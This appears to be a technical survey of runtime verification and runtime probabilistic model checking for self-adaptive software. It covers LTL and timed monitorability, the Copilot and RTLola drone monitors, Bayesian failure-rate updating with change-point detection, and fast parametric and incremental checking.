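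This construction gives each verdict at the earliest possible step. Some other algorithms report a violation only if the trace contains a complete explanation of it, so their verdicts can depend on how a property is written. For example, G *p* and G (*p* ∨ F *false*), where ∨ means "or", are equivalent because *false* can never become true. But explaining a violation of the second formula requires checking, step by step, that *false* never occurs in the rest of the run. No finite trace allows this, so these algorithms never report the violation.

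Translating a formula to a Büchi automaton and determinising that automaton can each increase the size exponentially. A formula of length *n* can therefore need a monitor with on the order of 2^(2ⁿ) states, and 2^(2ⁿ) is over 4 billion when *n* is 5. Better algorithms cannot remove this growth, because some formulas have no smaller deterministic monitor.

Formulas from real specifications are usually much easier to monitor. Bauer and colleagues generated monitors for 97 LTL formulas from a published collection of specifications. For the 54 that could produce a verdict, the number of monitor states was similar to the length of the formula. If a deterministic monitor is too large to build in advance, a nondeterministic one can track the set of possible states as events arrive, which saves memory but takes more computation per event.

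Concurrent systems can be much harder to monitor. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes monitors whose verdict does not depend on the order in which independent events arrive. This would suit a system whose components adapt separately and have no shared record of which acted first, but the worst-case size of these monitors grows faster than any fixed number of nested exponentials.

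### Monitorability and deadlines

For the other 43 formulas, the monitor consisted of a single undecided state. Pnueli and Zaks call a property monitorable after a given trace if some finite continuation leads to a verdict of true or false. Bauer and colleagues call a property monitorable if this holds after every finite trace. The 43 formulas are not monitorable under either definition, because no finite trace leads to a verdict.

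A natural requirement for self-adaptive software fails in the same way. "Every sensor change is eventually followed by reconfiguration" is

G (change → F reconfigure)

A runtime monitor can never reach a verdict on the formula, because every finite trace can continue in a way that satisfies it or in a way that violates it. The run satisfies the formula if the system next reconfigures and no sensor ever changes again, and violates it if a sensor changes and the system never reconfigures afterwards. A model checker can prove properties of this form, as UPPAAL did for the adaptation logic, because it can examine infinite runs of a model.

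Adding a deadline makes the property monitorable. In metric temporal logic, which adds time limits to LTL's operators, the 2-second version is

G (change → F≤2 reconfigure)

Suppose a sensor changes 10 seconds into the mission. If the system reconfigures at 11.4 seconds, the verdict stays undecided, because the system could still miss a later deadline. For the same reason, the monitor can never report that the property is true. If the system has not reconfigured by 12 seconds, the verdict immediately and permanently becomes false.

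When a violation consists of an event failing to occur, a monitor that runs only when events arrive may report it late. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (Grosen, Kauffman and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives the monitor the current time as well as the events. In one of its examples, event *a* must occur within 10 seconds and event *b* must not occur within 20. If *a* occurs at 3 seconds, an unrelated event follows at 7, and nothing else happens, the verdict is undecided at 7 seconds and true by 22.

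Changing a requirement so that a monitor can decide it also changes which behaviors satisfy it. A system that reconfigures after 2.1 seconds satisfies the original property but violates the version with a 2-second limit. The engineers therefore need a reason for choosing that limit.

*On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (Amara, Foughali and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple test for what a monitor can detect when a property is written in metric temporal logic. Engineers rewrite the formula using only "not", "and" and "until", then count the negations that apply to each "until" that has no time limit. A monitor can detect every violation if all the counts are odd, and every satisfaction if they are all even.

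In the 2-second property, "always" becomes an "until" under one negation. The "until" inside "eventually" has a deadline, so it does not count. The only "until" that counts is therefore under an odd number of negations, and a monitor can detect every violation. Without the deadline, the inner "until" also counts, and it is under an even number of negations. With one odd count and one even count, the formula passes neither test.

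Grosen and colleagues found that an algorithm can always determine whether a timed property is monitorable if engineers supply it as a deterministic timed automaton, but no algorithm can do this for every nondeterministic one. For deterministic automata, a computer can also calculate the minimum time before a verdict is possible, so the system need not consult the monitor sooner.

### Competing definitions of monitorability

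Pnueli and Zaks defined monitorability relative to a particular trace, and later researchers extended it to whole properties in two ways. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* (2019) distinguishes properties monitorable after every trace (strong monitorability) from those monitorable after at least one (weak monitorability). Amara and colleagues instead require a monitor that detects every violation or one that detects every satisfaction.

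This table applies these standards to some possible requirements.

| Property | Weakly monitorable | Strongly monitorable | Detects every violation | Detects every satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The speed never exceeds 5 m/s. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system reconfigures within 2 seconds of every change. | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The system places no order until it has verified a configuration. | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
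| After every change, the system places no order until it has verified the new configuration. | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| If the system starts in automatic mode, it eventually reconfigures after every change. | Yes | No | No | No |
| The system eventually reconfigures after every change. | No | No | No | No |

Safety properties are those whose violations a monitor can always detect, and co-safety properties are those whose satisfaction it can always detect. Bauer and colleagues point out that strong monitorability covers more than these two classes, contrary to a common belief that monitoring suits only safety properties.

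The fourth property in the table shows the drawback of including the rest. The monitor reports any order that the system places too early. But if the system changes configuration and then never places an order or finishes a verification, it violates the property and the monitor never reports it. *An Operational Guide to Monitorability* gives a similar example, "failure never occurs and eventually success is reached", which is monitorable under Pnueli and Zaks's definition but not under several others.

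For an assurance case, detecting every violation is usually the most useful standard, because engineers want to treat the absence of an alarm as evidence, although that evidence covers only the trace so far. For debugging, weak monitorability may be enough, since even an occasional verdict can expose a fault.

*Ain't No Stopping Us Monitoring Now* (2022) argues that engineers need not restrict themselves to monitorable properties, because they can monitor two approximations of the original property, one a safety property and the other a co-safety property. Together these produce every verdict that is possible for the original. The fifth property in the table would then get a verdict whenever the system starts in manual mode. If it starts in automatic mode, no verdict is possible, and the monitor should report this so that operators don't take the lack of an alarm as evidence that the property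 holds. The monitors that Bauer and colleagues generate can do so, because they have a separate state for traces after which no verdict is possible.

### Provisional verdicts

Engineers can also get a verdict on a non-monitorable property by evaluating the trace as if it had just ended. LTL over completed finite traces does this with two verdicts, true and false. "Eventually" then means "before the end of the trace". This suits a finished log, such as the record of a completed mission, but is misleading during operation because the verdict can change repeatedly as the trace grows.

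Bauer and colleagues also proposed a four-valued version, which keeps the two final verdicts and replaces "undecided" with "presumably true" and "presumably false". The provisional verdict is the one that would apply if the trace ended now. The three approaches give these results for "every sensor change is eventually followed by reconfiguration":

| Trace so far | Completed-trace verdict | Three-valued verdict | Four-valued verdict |
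|---|---|---|---|
| idle | True | ? | Presumably true |
| idle, change | False | ? | Presumably false |
| idle, change, reconfigure | True | ? | Presumably true |
| idle, change, reconfigure, change | False | ? | Presumably false |

An operator can tell from a four-valued verdict, but not from a three-valued one, whether the system still has to respond to a change. But "presumably false" is not evidence of a fault. If the vehicle stopped on this verdict, it would stop after every sensor change, before the planner had time to respond. Automatic fallback should depend on a final verdict or an explicit deadline.

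### Missing and delayed events

So far, we have assumed that the monitor receives every event immediately and in the right order. In a distributed system, messages can arrive late or not at all. Suppose the system must reconfigure within 2 seconds of a sensor change. A sensor changes at 10 seconds and the system reconfigures at 11.9, but the message about the reconfiguration reaches the monitor at 12.3. If the monitor reports a violation just after 12 seconds, it raises a false alarm.

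If messages take at most half a second and carry accurate timestamps, the monitor can avoid this by waiting until 12.5 seconds, but it then reports every genuine violation half a second later. If the delay has no known limit, the monitor can never distinguish a missing reconfiguration from a late message. *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) handles gaps with a three-valued logic in which a statement stays unknown until the monitor has received the relevant information.

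Some events are invisible to the monitor even when all messages arrive. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, asks when an observer can infer a hidden fault from what it can see. If runs with and without the fault look identical, no monitor can detect it. If the fault always eventually causes a visible symptom, a monitor can detect it, but the delay may be arbitrarily long. Engineers who want to enforce a 2-second response to a hidden fault therefore have to show that the symptom will appear and how soon.

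### Copilot and RTLola

Engineers often want to monitor averages, trends or distances, which are awkward to express in LTL. Stream-based tools let them define such quantities as equations over streams of sensor readings. Two of these tools, Copilot and RTLola, have flown on drones.

Copilot, which NASA uses on experimental vehicles, translates monitors into C code. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thermostat that averages the last five temperature readings and triggers an action when the average falls below 18 °C or rises above 21 °C. Copilot accepts only monitors that need a limited amount of history, so each one runs in a fixed amount of memory. The generated code contains no loops or recursion, which helps keep its running time predictable.

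Engineers can write requirements in a restricted form of English instead of starting from equations. *From Requirements to Autonomous Flight* (Dutle, Titolo et al., 2020) describes a NASA project in which software translates such requirements into temporal logic and then into Copilot monitors, which engineers integrated into autonomous flight software.

A monitor can have bugs too, so Scott and colleagues built CopilotVerifier, which attempts to prove that each monitor's C code triggers the same actions as the original specification at every step. They built it in just under a year, and it exposed several bugs in Copilot, which generates the C code. In one, the code gave the sign of 0 as 1 instead of 0. For a monitor that detects when a drone comes too close to another aircraft, CopilotVerifier completed the main proof in less than a second.

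The proof still depends on the C compiler and on the functions that respond to an alarm. It also does not show that the engineers specified the right property.

NASA's Langley Research Center flew drones with monitors that CopilotVerifier had checked. The monitors warned before potentially dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a GPS signal. The evidence that the monitors used limited time and memory came from randomised tests and measurements, so it is weaker than the proof about their output.

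RTLola can also evaluate a stream at fixed intervals. For example, it can recalculate the average altitude over the past minute every second. This lets the monitor check deadlines and raise an alarm when an expected event has not arrived. In *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020) translated specifications for the German Aerospace Center's unmanned aircraft into monitors that run on a separate reconfigurable chip, so they do not take computing time from the flight software. For monitors that run as software, *An Intermediate Program Representation for Optimizing Stream-Based Languages* (2025) reports a new framework that ran significantly faster than RTLola's existing interpreter in several real-world case studies.

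The most extensive trial was a three-year project with the aircraft manufacturer Volocopter. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2024) describes how RTLola monitors were used on recorded logs, in simulation, on the aircraft's hardware and in test flights of the VoloDrone, a cargo drone that can carry up to 200 kilograms. Under one specification, similar to the 2-second rule, the monitor reports a violation if the remote-control system loses its connection to the main controller and does not switch to the secondary one within 200 milliseconds.

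Each monitor ran in at least two of the four settings, but not all of them reached a test flight. In flight, the monitor ran in the ground station and informed the remote pilot, who remained responsible for any response. Baumeister and colleagues do not give flight hours or overhead figures. The trial shows that a manufacturer can use the same specification from log analysis to flight, but it provides little evidence of how reliably the monitors catch faults. Volocopter's safety target is one failure per billion flight hours, which no series of test flights could demonstrate.

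### Monitors for a changing system

Self-adaptive software may need to change its monitors as well as its configuration. The usual method is to install a new monitor and restart it, but this discards whatever the old one had recorded.

Suppose a system must reconfigure within 2 seconds of a sensor change, and an operator extends the deadline to 3 seconds when 1.5 seconds have passed and the system has not yet reconfigured. If the monitor is restarted to apply the new deadline, it loses its record of the sensor change and will not detect a missed deadline. *Runtime Verification of Self-Adaptive Systems with Changing Requirements* (2023) presents a method that modifies the monitor's automaton while keeping its intermediate results. The method was more than five times faster than redeploying and restarting the monitor.

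Engineers can also get more verdicts by giving the monitor a model of the system. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta (2019) call this assumption-based runtime verification and note that engineers nearly always know something about the system, for example from models they made during design. In Bollig's example, a system produces exactly one of two events, an error or a harmless event. Once the harmless event appears, a monitor with this model can report "true" for the property that no error ever occurs. It could never confirm that property without the model.

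This is riskier for self-adaptive software, because an adaptation can make the model wrong. If a new component can fail even after the harmless event, the monitor will miss that failure because it has already given its final verdict and stopped running.

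## Keeping the probabilistic model in step with the running system

Model-based monitors and model checkers need an accurate model. Model drift is growing disagreement between a model and the system or environment it describes. The usual remedy is to keep the model's structure and re-estimate its probabilities from monitoring data, which works when only the probabilities have changed.

### The medical-assistance system as a Markov chain

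Calinescu and colleagues represent their medical-assistance system as a Markov chain in which each state is a stage in handling a request. Each service's failure rate, such as 0.04 for the alarm service, is the probability of moving from that service to a failure state.

The limit of 0.005 on failed alarms after an analysis becomes a formula in probabilistic temporal logic:

analysis-service ⇒ P≤0.005 [¬request U failed-alarm]

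The part in brackets means that an alarm fails before the next request arrives, so the formula does not count an alarm failure during a later request against an earlier analysis. The same chain is used to check other requirements. One sets a limit of 0.14 on the probability that any service ever fails, and another sets a limit of 10 units on the expected cost of a request, given a cost for each service. A single out-of-date failure rate can therefore make several verdicts wrong.

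### Updating a failure rate

In *Model Evolution by Run-Time Parameter Adaptation*, Epifani, Ghezzi and colleagues (2009) proposed continuing to update such a model after release. A Bayesian estimator updates its probabilities from observations of the running system, and engineers or the system itself can then analyse the updated model to detect or predict violations. They demonstrated this in numerical simulations of a system built from web services.

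A Bayesian estimate starts from a prior, which expresses what engineers believed before they saw the new data. Suppose the prior failure rate is *p*₀ and engineers give it the weight of *n*₀ earlier observations. After *k* failures in *n* new calls, the standard estimate is

*p* = (*n*₀*p*₀ + *k*) / (*n*₀ + *n*)

For illustration, suppose engineers give the alarm service's assumed failure rate of 0.04 the same weight as 500 observed calls, and the monitor then records 30 failures in 500 calls. The prior counts as 20 failures in 500 calls, so the new estimate is (20 + 30) / 1,000 = 0.05. With the usual beta distribution for the prior, the true rate has a 95% probability of being between about 0.037 and 0.064.

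The same method works for a state with more than two exits, such as one that represents the result of an analysis, with a separate count for each exit.

At a failure rate of 0.05, the probability that a failed alarm follows an analysis is about 0.006, which is over the limit. The system would then look for another supplier.

### How much history to keep

The weight of the prior determines how quickly the estimate reacts. Every row of this table starts from a rate of 0.04. The system violates its requirement if the true rate is above about 0.0417.

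| Weight of the prior (calls) | Estimate after 3 failures in 50 calls | Estimate after 30 failures in 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| 500 | 0.042 | 0.050 |
| 10,000 | 0.040 | 0.041 |

If the true rate is still 4%, three or more failures in 50 calls happen by chance about a third of the time, so a light prior would often lead the system to abandon a good supplier. With the heaviest prior, the estimate is still below the limit after 500 calls in which 6% failed.

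Even a weak prior eventually grows strong, because each estimate becomes the prior for the next. Suppose a service that has failed in 4% of its calls suddenly begins to fail in 10%. The estimate will cross the limit after about 300 more calls if it is based on 10,000 earlier ones, but only after about 30,000 if it is based on a million.

One solution is to discount old data. Calinescu and colleagues include a method with "observation ageing" in their list of learning methods. In a simple version, the estimator multiplies the weight of every earlier observation by 0.998 each time a new one arrives, so a call from 500 calls ago has about 37% of its original weight. After the same jump from 4% to 10%, the estimate crosses the limit after about 15 calls on average, however long the service has been running. However, the estimate keeps fluctuating even when the true rate is constant. At a constant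 4%, it would be above the limit almost 40% of the time.

Change-point detection instead looks for the point at which the rate changed. Suppose the monitor records 20 failures in 500 calls, then 12 in the next 100. A detector compares two explanations, one with a single rate throughout and one with a different rate for the last 100 calls. With the best-fitting rates in each case, the data are about 70 times as likely under the second explanation. Two rates always fit at least as well as one, and the detector also chooses where to put the break, so it should require a large ratio before it reports a change. Once it reports one, the estimator can discard the first 500 calls and use only the last 100, which give a failure rate of 12%.

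Epifani, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli (2010), in *Change-point detection for black-box services*, applied the idea to services whose inner workings the customer cannot see. Zhao, Calinescu and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Change-Point Detection for Runtime Probabilistic Model Checking*, combined a detector with a Bayesian estimator that produces ranges instead of single values. They point out that Bayesian estimators alone react slowly to sudden changes, which leads to poor verification results. In their experiments, the combination handled a wide range of sudden changes effectively. A slow deterioration has no single moment of change to detect, so discounting may suit it better.

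Neither method helps with a supplier that the system has stopped using. After a switch, the monitor records only calls to the new supplier, so the estimate for the old one stays the same even if that supplier has since fixed the problem. Unless the system sends the old supplier occasional test calls, it may be choosing on outdated evidence.

### Carrying uncertainty into the verdict

A point estimate, such as 0.05, does not show how much data supports it. In the worked example, the 95% interval for the alarm service's failure rate puts the probability that a failed alarm follows an analysis between about 0.0045 and 0.0077. The limit of 0.005 is inside that range, so the verdict at 95% confidence should be "undecided", although the point estimate gives "violated".

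Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification with Confidence Intervals to Establish Quality of Service Properties*, built a tool called FACT that produces such verdicts. Engineers supply a Markov chain with some unknown probabilities, a requirement, a confidence level and counts of how often the system made each transition. FACT then works in four steps:

1. It uses the model checker PRISM to derive an algebraic expression for the required quantity in terms of the unknown probabilities.
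2. It calculates a confidence interval for each unknown from the counts.
3. It finds the lowest and highest values that the expression can take within those intervals.
4. It compares this range with the limit. The requirement is satisfied if the whole range is on the right side of the limit, violated if the whole range is on the wrong side, and undecided if the range contains the limit.

The confidence levels multiply, so two unknowns from different states each need a confidence interval of about 97.5% for the result to hold with 95% confidence. If the result depends mostly on one unknown, FACT can shift confidence to the other, which narrows the first interval and widens the second. In tests on a simulated web application, this narrowed the final 95% intervals by an average of 3% to 14%, depending on the requirement.

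In a second test, on a wireless sensor network, point estimates and FACT led to different design choices. Engineers had to choose the time between communication rounds. Longer gaps save energy in normal operation but use more at start-up. A point estimate from 1,000 observations made every setting from 6,000 to 20,000 milliseconds look acceptable. At 99% confidence, FACT accepted only settings from 8,000 to 14,000 milliseconds.

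The size of this difference is doubtful, because in Calinescu and colleagues' worked example for the web application, the intervals for individual probabilities are more than twice as wide as their formula gives. Applying the formula to the sensor network gives an acceptable range of about 7,000 to 17,000 milliseconds. The error is on the safe side, since wider intervals make the tool reach a definite verdict less often. The argument against point estimates still holds, because a setting of 18,000 milliseconds is still acceptable under a point estimate but not under the interval.

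Reaching a definite verdict can take a lot of data when a system operates close to its limit. If the alarm service's true failure rate is exactly 4%, it takes about 49,000 alarm calls to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 4.17%. A system that waits for a definite verdict would be without one most of the time, so engineers have to decide in advance what it does in the meantime. In the worked example, the probability that the system is violating its requirement is about 89%. That is probably enough reason to switch suppliers if switching causes little disruption, but perhaps not if it interrupts a patient's care.

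The prior may also be uncertain. One engineer might put the alarm service's original rate at 0.03 and another at 0.05, both giving their estimate the weight of 500 calls. After 2 failures in 50 new calls, their estimates are 0.031 and 0.049, on opposite sides of the limit. After 30 failures in 500 new calls, they are 0.045 and 0.055, so both engineers conclude that the rate is too high. Updating a set of priors, rather than one, shows when a conclusion depends on whose estimate the system started with.

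A robot may never experience a catastrophic failure, so its own record gives almost no information about how often such failures occur. In *Bayesian learning for the robust verification of autonomous robots*, Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues therefore use one method to learn the rates of regular events and another for singular events such as catastrophic failures. Both methods combine prior knowledge with observation and give a range for each rate.

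Priors can also come from earlier missions. In an example from *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018), a robot on its 50th mission starts with its existing estimates and updates them as it works. The robot doesn't have to relearn everything, but this approach assumes that the new mission resembles the previous 49. If conditions have changed, the robot has the heavy-prior problem from the start.

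### What new probabilities cannot repair

All of these methods assume that the model has the right states and transitions. Calinescu and colleagues say in the FACT paper that engineers can typically get this structure right but find the probabilities much harder. This is reasonable for a workflow that the engineers designed themselves, but less so for outside services and physical surroundings.

A Markov chain can be wrong because the system's next step depends on more than the chain's current state. Suppose the alarm service is in an outage 5% of the time, and fails in 61% of calls during outages and 1% of calls otherwise. Its overall failure rate is 4%, and with enough data every method above will estimate that correctly. Suppose also that the system retries a failed alarm once, immediately. A chain with one failure rate gives a probability of 0.04² = 0.0016 that both attempts fail. But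 a failed first attempt often means that an outage is in progress, so the true probability is about 0.019, nearly 12 times as high. More data will not correct this error. The chain needs separate states for normal operation and outages.

Bursts of failures also make the intervals too narrow, because the formulas treat calls as independent. Fifty calls during one outage provide much less information than 50 calls spread over a month.

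Engineers can look for this kind of error by comparing the model with data that were not used to estimate its parameters. In the example, they could measure how often two attempts in a row fail and compare the result with 0.0016.

A failure that has no state in the model is harder to detect. If the alarm service begins to send alarms to the wrong address and reports each one as delivered, the monitor counts them as successes, and the estimated failure rate may even fall. Checking the estimates cannot reveal the problem, because the system never records whether an alarm reached the right address. Somebody has to add a new state and a way to observe it, such as a confirmation from the person who received the alarm.

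Software can learn some of a model's structure from recorded traces. One common approach starts with a separate state for every distinct history in the traces, then merges states that are followed by similar events with similar frequencies. With enough data, this could separate outages from normal operation, because a call that follows several failures has a very different chance of success from other calls. The approach cannot produce a state for a situation that is missing from the traces, and it needs much more data than updating a single rate. Calinescu and colleagues listed model learning among the open problems in 2012. They had earlier inferred how a component behaves from its inputs and outputs. Their method worked in tests on Java data structures, but it depended on the component behaving regularly.

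More recent research combines the predictions of several candidate models. *Taming Model Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems Using Bayesian Model Averaging* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2022) reports that this was cost-effective in a robotics example. In Bayesian model averaging, each model's weight depends on how well it explains the data. If the chain with outages has a weight of 0.7 and the simpler chain 0.3, the combined probability that both attempts fail is 0.7 × 0.019 + 0.3 × 0.0016, or about 0.014. *Many-objective Self-adaptation under Model Uncertainty* (Camilli, Mirandola and Scandurra, 2025) addresses the same problem for systems with many competing objectives. Averaging makes the system less dependent on one engineer's choice of structure, but it cannot account for outages if none of the candidate models includes them.

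## Rechecking requirements within a time budget

After a monitor updates the model, the system has to recheck its requirements in time to act on the result. The underwater vehicle has 2 seconds after a sensor's rate changes. If it checks throughput and energy separately for each of its 147 configurations, it has to complete 294 checks in that time, which leaves less than 7 milliseconds for each.

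An ordinary probabilistic model checker can take much longer than that. It builds every state of the model, then solves a system of equations with one equation per state. Solving *n* equations directly takes on the order of *n*³ operations, so doubling the number of states multiplies the work by about eight. On the DeltaIoT network, exhaustive analysis took about a minute per configuration. Filieri, Tamburrelli and Ghezzi add in *Supporting Self-adaptation via Quantitative Verification and Sensitivity Analysis at Run Time* that these tools were designed for offline analysis, whereas a self-adaptive system may have to run the check on a device as limited as a sensor network node.

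Engineers can do most of the algebra before deployment, reuse results from earlier checks, or estimate the answer from random simulations.

### Deriving a formula before deployment

Parametric model checking leaves the changeable probabilities in a model as symbols and derives a formula for the required quantity in advance. At runtime, the system only has to substitute the latest measurements into the formula. Filieri and colleagues' tool WM takes this approach.

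The derivation separates absorbing states, which the chain never leaves, from transient ones, which it eventually leaves for good. The matrix *Q* holds the probabilities of moving from one transient state to another in one step, and *A* holds the probabilities of moving from a transient state to an absorbing one. The entries of *Q*² give the probabilities of moving between transient states in exactly two steps, those of *Q*³ in three, and so on. Adding them all up gives the expected number of visits to each transient state:

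*N* = *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + … = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents taking no steps. The product *NA* then gives the probability of ending in each absorbing state.

For the medical-assistance system's limit on failed alarms, the chain starts at the analysis. Let *y* be the failure rate of the analysis service and *x* that of the alarm service:

| From | To analysis | To result | To alarm | To failed alarm |
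|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 0 | 1 − *y* | 0 | 0 |
| Result | 0 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Alarm | 0 | 0 | 0 | *x* |

The first three columns of numbers are *Q*, and the last is the relevant column of *A*. The rows add up to less than 1 because the remaining probability leads to other endings, such as a change of drugs. Treating these as endings keeps later requests out of the calculation.

The only way to reach the alarm from the analysis is in two steps, with probability (1 − *y*) × 0.12. This is also the expected number of visits to the alarm state, so the probability of a failed alarm is

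*P* = (1 − *y*) × 0.12 × *x*

which is the formula that Calinescu and colleagues give. A workflow with loops needs the full inverse. For example, if the system retries a failed alarm with probability *r*, the chain can return to the alarm state again and again. The expected number of visits is then multiplied by 1 + *xr* + (*xr*)² + …, which is 1/(1 − *xr*). Inverting the matrix adds up such infinite series automatically.

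With *y* = 0.0015, the formula gives the values found earlier, about 0.0048 when *x* is 0.04 and 0.0060 when *x* is 0.05. *P* reaches the limit of 0.005 when *x* is about 0.0417. While *y* stays the same, the system can therefore check the requirement by comparing the alarm service's failure rate with 0.0417, and it can reject any alternative supplier whose rate is higher.

Because *P* always rises with *x*, the system needs to check only the two ends of an interval. For the earlier 95% interval of about 0.037 to 0.064, the verdict is still undecided, however fast the check is.

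In this formula, *x* affects *P* much more than *y* does. If *x* rises by one percentage point, *P* rises by about 0.0012. If *y* rises by the same amount, *P* falls by about 0.00005, because fewer analyses lead to an alarm. The alarm service is therefore the one to monitor closely and replace first. A less reliable analysis service makes this requirement slightly easier to meet but makes the whole system worse, which is a reason to check all the requirements together.

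### What the formulas cost

Filieri and colleagues compared formula evaluation with two ordinary probabilistic model checkers, PRISM and MRMC, on 128 randomly generated Markov chains of 50 to 500 states. Four states in each chain had probabilities that could change, which gave about 40 parameters on average. Formula evaluation time stayed nearly constant as the chains grew, because it depends mostly on the number of parameters. The model checkers took orders of magnitude longer, and their times rose quickly with chain size.

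The comparison left out the time PRISM takes to build the model, which favored PRISM. However, it covered only one simple kind of property, the probability of reaching a particular end state, and random chains may not resemble real software. Filieri and colleagues also consider the two model checkers fast enough for many applications, and recommend formulas for environments that change very often.

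Deriving the formula can take a lot of time and memory. In one of the two methods, which works directly on the matrices, each additional state with changeable probabilities multiplies the work by roughly the number of transitions out of a state. With five transitions per state, four changeable states multiply the work by 625, and ten multiply it by almost 10 million. In tests on models of no more than 30 states, the slowest derivation took about five and a half minutes, and the largest nearly filled the computer's 8 GB of memory.

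The other method solves a system of symbolic equations and exploits the fact that most states in a software model lead to only a few others. It never took more than 5 minutes on models with 100 states and up to 45 parameters. PARAM, an earlier parametric model checker, always took more than 5 hours on models of over 80 states with only 10 parameters. Filieri and colleagues recommend the matrix method for very large models with few changeable states, or when many processors are available. They prefer the equation method when many states can change and the work has to run on one processor.

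Both methods assume that engineers can predict which probabilities will change and that these are a small fraction of the total. If the share of results that call for an alarm changes, for example, the formula still uses 0.12 and gives the wrong answer. Replacing 0.12 with a third symbol would add almost no work in this small model, but engineers cannot do the same for every probability in a large one. They also need a new formula if the workflow changes, for example because the system adds a service that informs relatives.

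Long formulas can also produce rounding errors. Filieri and colleagues derive theirs with exact fractions, but the C code that runs on the device uses approximate decimal arithmetic. Two algebraically equivalent versions of a formula can then give different results, so engineers need to test the generated code as well as the algebra.

### Faster derivation for more complex systems

Even a small model can take too long to check if it has many parameters. In *Fast Parametric Model Checking through Model Fragmentation*, Fang, Calinescu and colleagues (2021) modelled the currency-trading system with two suppliers for each of its six services and the option of retrying each one. The model has only 29 states and 58 transitions, but it has 29 parameters. Given an hour, neither PRISM nor Storm, another widely used model checker, could derive a formula for the probability of success.

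One way to save time is to prepare formulas for common arrangements of components in advance. If a system tries one supplier and turns to a second only when the first fails, and their probabilities of success are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the operation succeeds with probability *p*₁ + (1 − *p*₁)*p*₂. Calinescu, Paterson and Johnson (2019), in *Efficient Parametric Model Checking Using Domain Knowledge*, store such formulas in a library and insert them into the formula for the whole system. They report that this is several orders of magnitude faster than existing tools and produces much smaller formulas. Somebody has to build the library first, and theirs covers two kinds of software: systems made from online services, and applications spread over several layers of servers.

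Fang and colleagues' method needs no library. An algorithm divides the model into fragments, each of which the chain can enter through only one state. The tool derives formulas for each fragment separately, replaces the fragment with a single state, and then analyses the resulting smaller model. It outputs a list of short formulas to evaluate in order, which can be much simpler than a single multiplied-out formula. The method cannot divide a group of states that all lead directly to one another.

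In *Fast Parametric Model Checking with Applications to Software Performability Analysis* (2023), Fang, Calinescu and colleagues extended the method to expected costs and times and tested it on 62 variants of three models. Their tool first estimates whether a model needs dividing and, if not, passes it to Storm. They report that it can analyse models too complex for existing methods, but also say that engineers seldom use parametric model checking because it scales poorly.

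### Reusing results from the previous check

Incremental model checking recalculates only the results that a change can affect. *Incremental Quantitative Verification for Markov Decision Processes*, by Kwiatkowska, Parker and Qu, presents a version for models that combine chance with choices, such as which of two processes acts first. For these models, the checker calculates the highest or lowest probability over every way of making the choices.

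Their method relies on strongly connected components, which are the largest groups of states in which every state can reach every other. A loop of retries would form one such component, while a state that the system never revisits forms a component by itself. The checker then works as follows:

1. It divides the model into components and orders them so that each comes after all the components it leads to.
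2. It calculates the probabilities for each component in that order and stores them.
3. When some transition probabilities change, it marks the components that contain them and every component that can lead to those.
4. It goes through the marked components in order. If a component's own probabilities and the results for the states it leads to have not changed, it keeps the stored result. Otherwise it recalculates.

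In the medical system, a change in the analysis service's failure rate does not affect what happens once the system has called the alarm service, so the stored result for the alarm state is still valid. A change in the alarm service's failure rate affects the results for both the alarm state and the analysis state, because an analysis can lead to an alarm.

To save more time, the checker can ignore changes smaller than the accuracy that engineers need. Kwiatkowska and colleagues prove that the resulting error from one update stays within the chosen tolerance. Small changes could still add up over many updates, so the checker should compare each new value with the one it used in its last calculation, not just with the value from the previous update.

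In *On Incremental Quantitative Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Kwiatkowska, Parker and colleagues timed an improved version on a six-core computer. In each test, they changed the probabilities at three randomly chosen states. The table gives some of their results.

| Model | States | Standard method (seconds) | Divided into components (seconds) | Incremental (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
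| Agreement between two processes | 32,486 | 63 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Agreement between three processes | 2,259,817 | 478 | 9.4 | 0.4 |
| Choosing a network address | 2,288,771 | 575 | 14.1 | 1.9 |
| Flight software for a Mars rover | 2,955,064 | 97 | 14.9 | 2.6 |

On average across all the models, the incremental method was more than ten times as fast as the best method that started from scratch. In all four of these examples, though, the larger time saving came from dividing the model into components and processing them in parallel, which speeds up even the first check.

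The benefit of reuse varies widely. In the original tests by Kwiatkowska and colleagues, checking one version of the two-process model took 5.3 seconds from scratch and 0.03 seconds incrementally. Checking a slightly larger version took 11.1 seconds from scratch and 11.2 seconds incrementally. If a change affects a part of the model that most other states lead to, the checker has to recalculate nearly everything. Filieri and colleagues therefore object that incremental methods provide no guarantee about how long a check will take. This is a serious drawback for a system with a fixed deadline, which has to allow for the slowest case.

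These methods also require the model's structure to stay the same. No probability can change to or from zero, because that would add or remove a transition. In *Incremental Runtime Verification of Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues removed this restriction for changes such as a different number of messages that a device sends before claiming a network address. Their tool works out which states the change affects and rebuilds only those. It then starts the new analysis from the best choices found in the old model.

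Rebuilding the model this way saved much more time than reusing the analysis. For about 100 versions of the rover model, each with 2.4 to 3 million states, average construction time fell from about 43 seconds to 3.5, while analysis time fell only from 6.9 seconds to 6.8. Incremental analysis was at best about twice as fast on any model, and in two cases it was slightly slower. Forejt and colleagues show that a self-adaptive system whose structure changes may gain more from faster model construction than from faster analysis.

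### Caching and looking ahead

A system that often returns to the same conditions can store each verdict and reuse it. A stored verdict is valid only for the same model, requirement and parameter values, so the system must discard it when any of these change.

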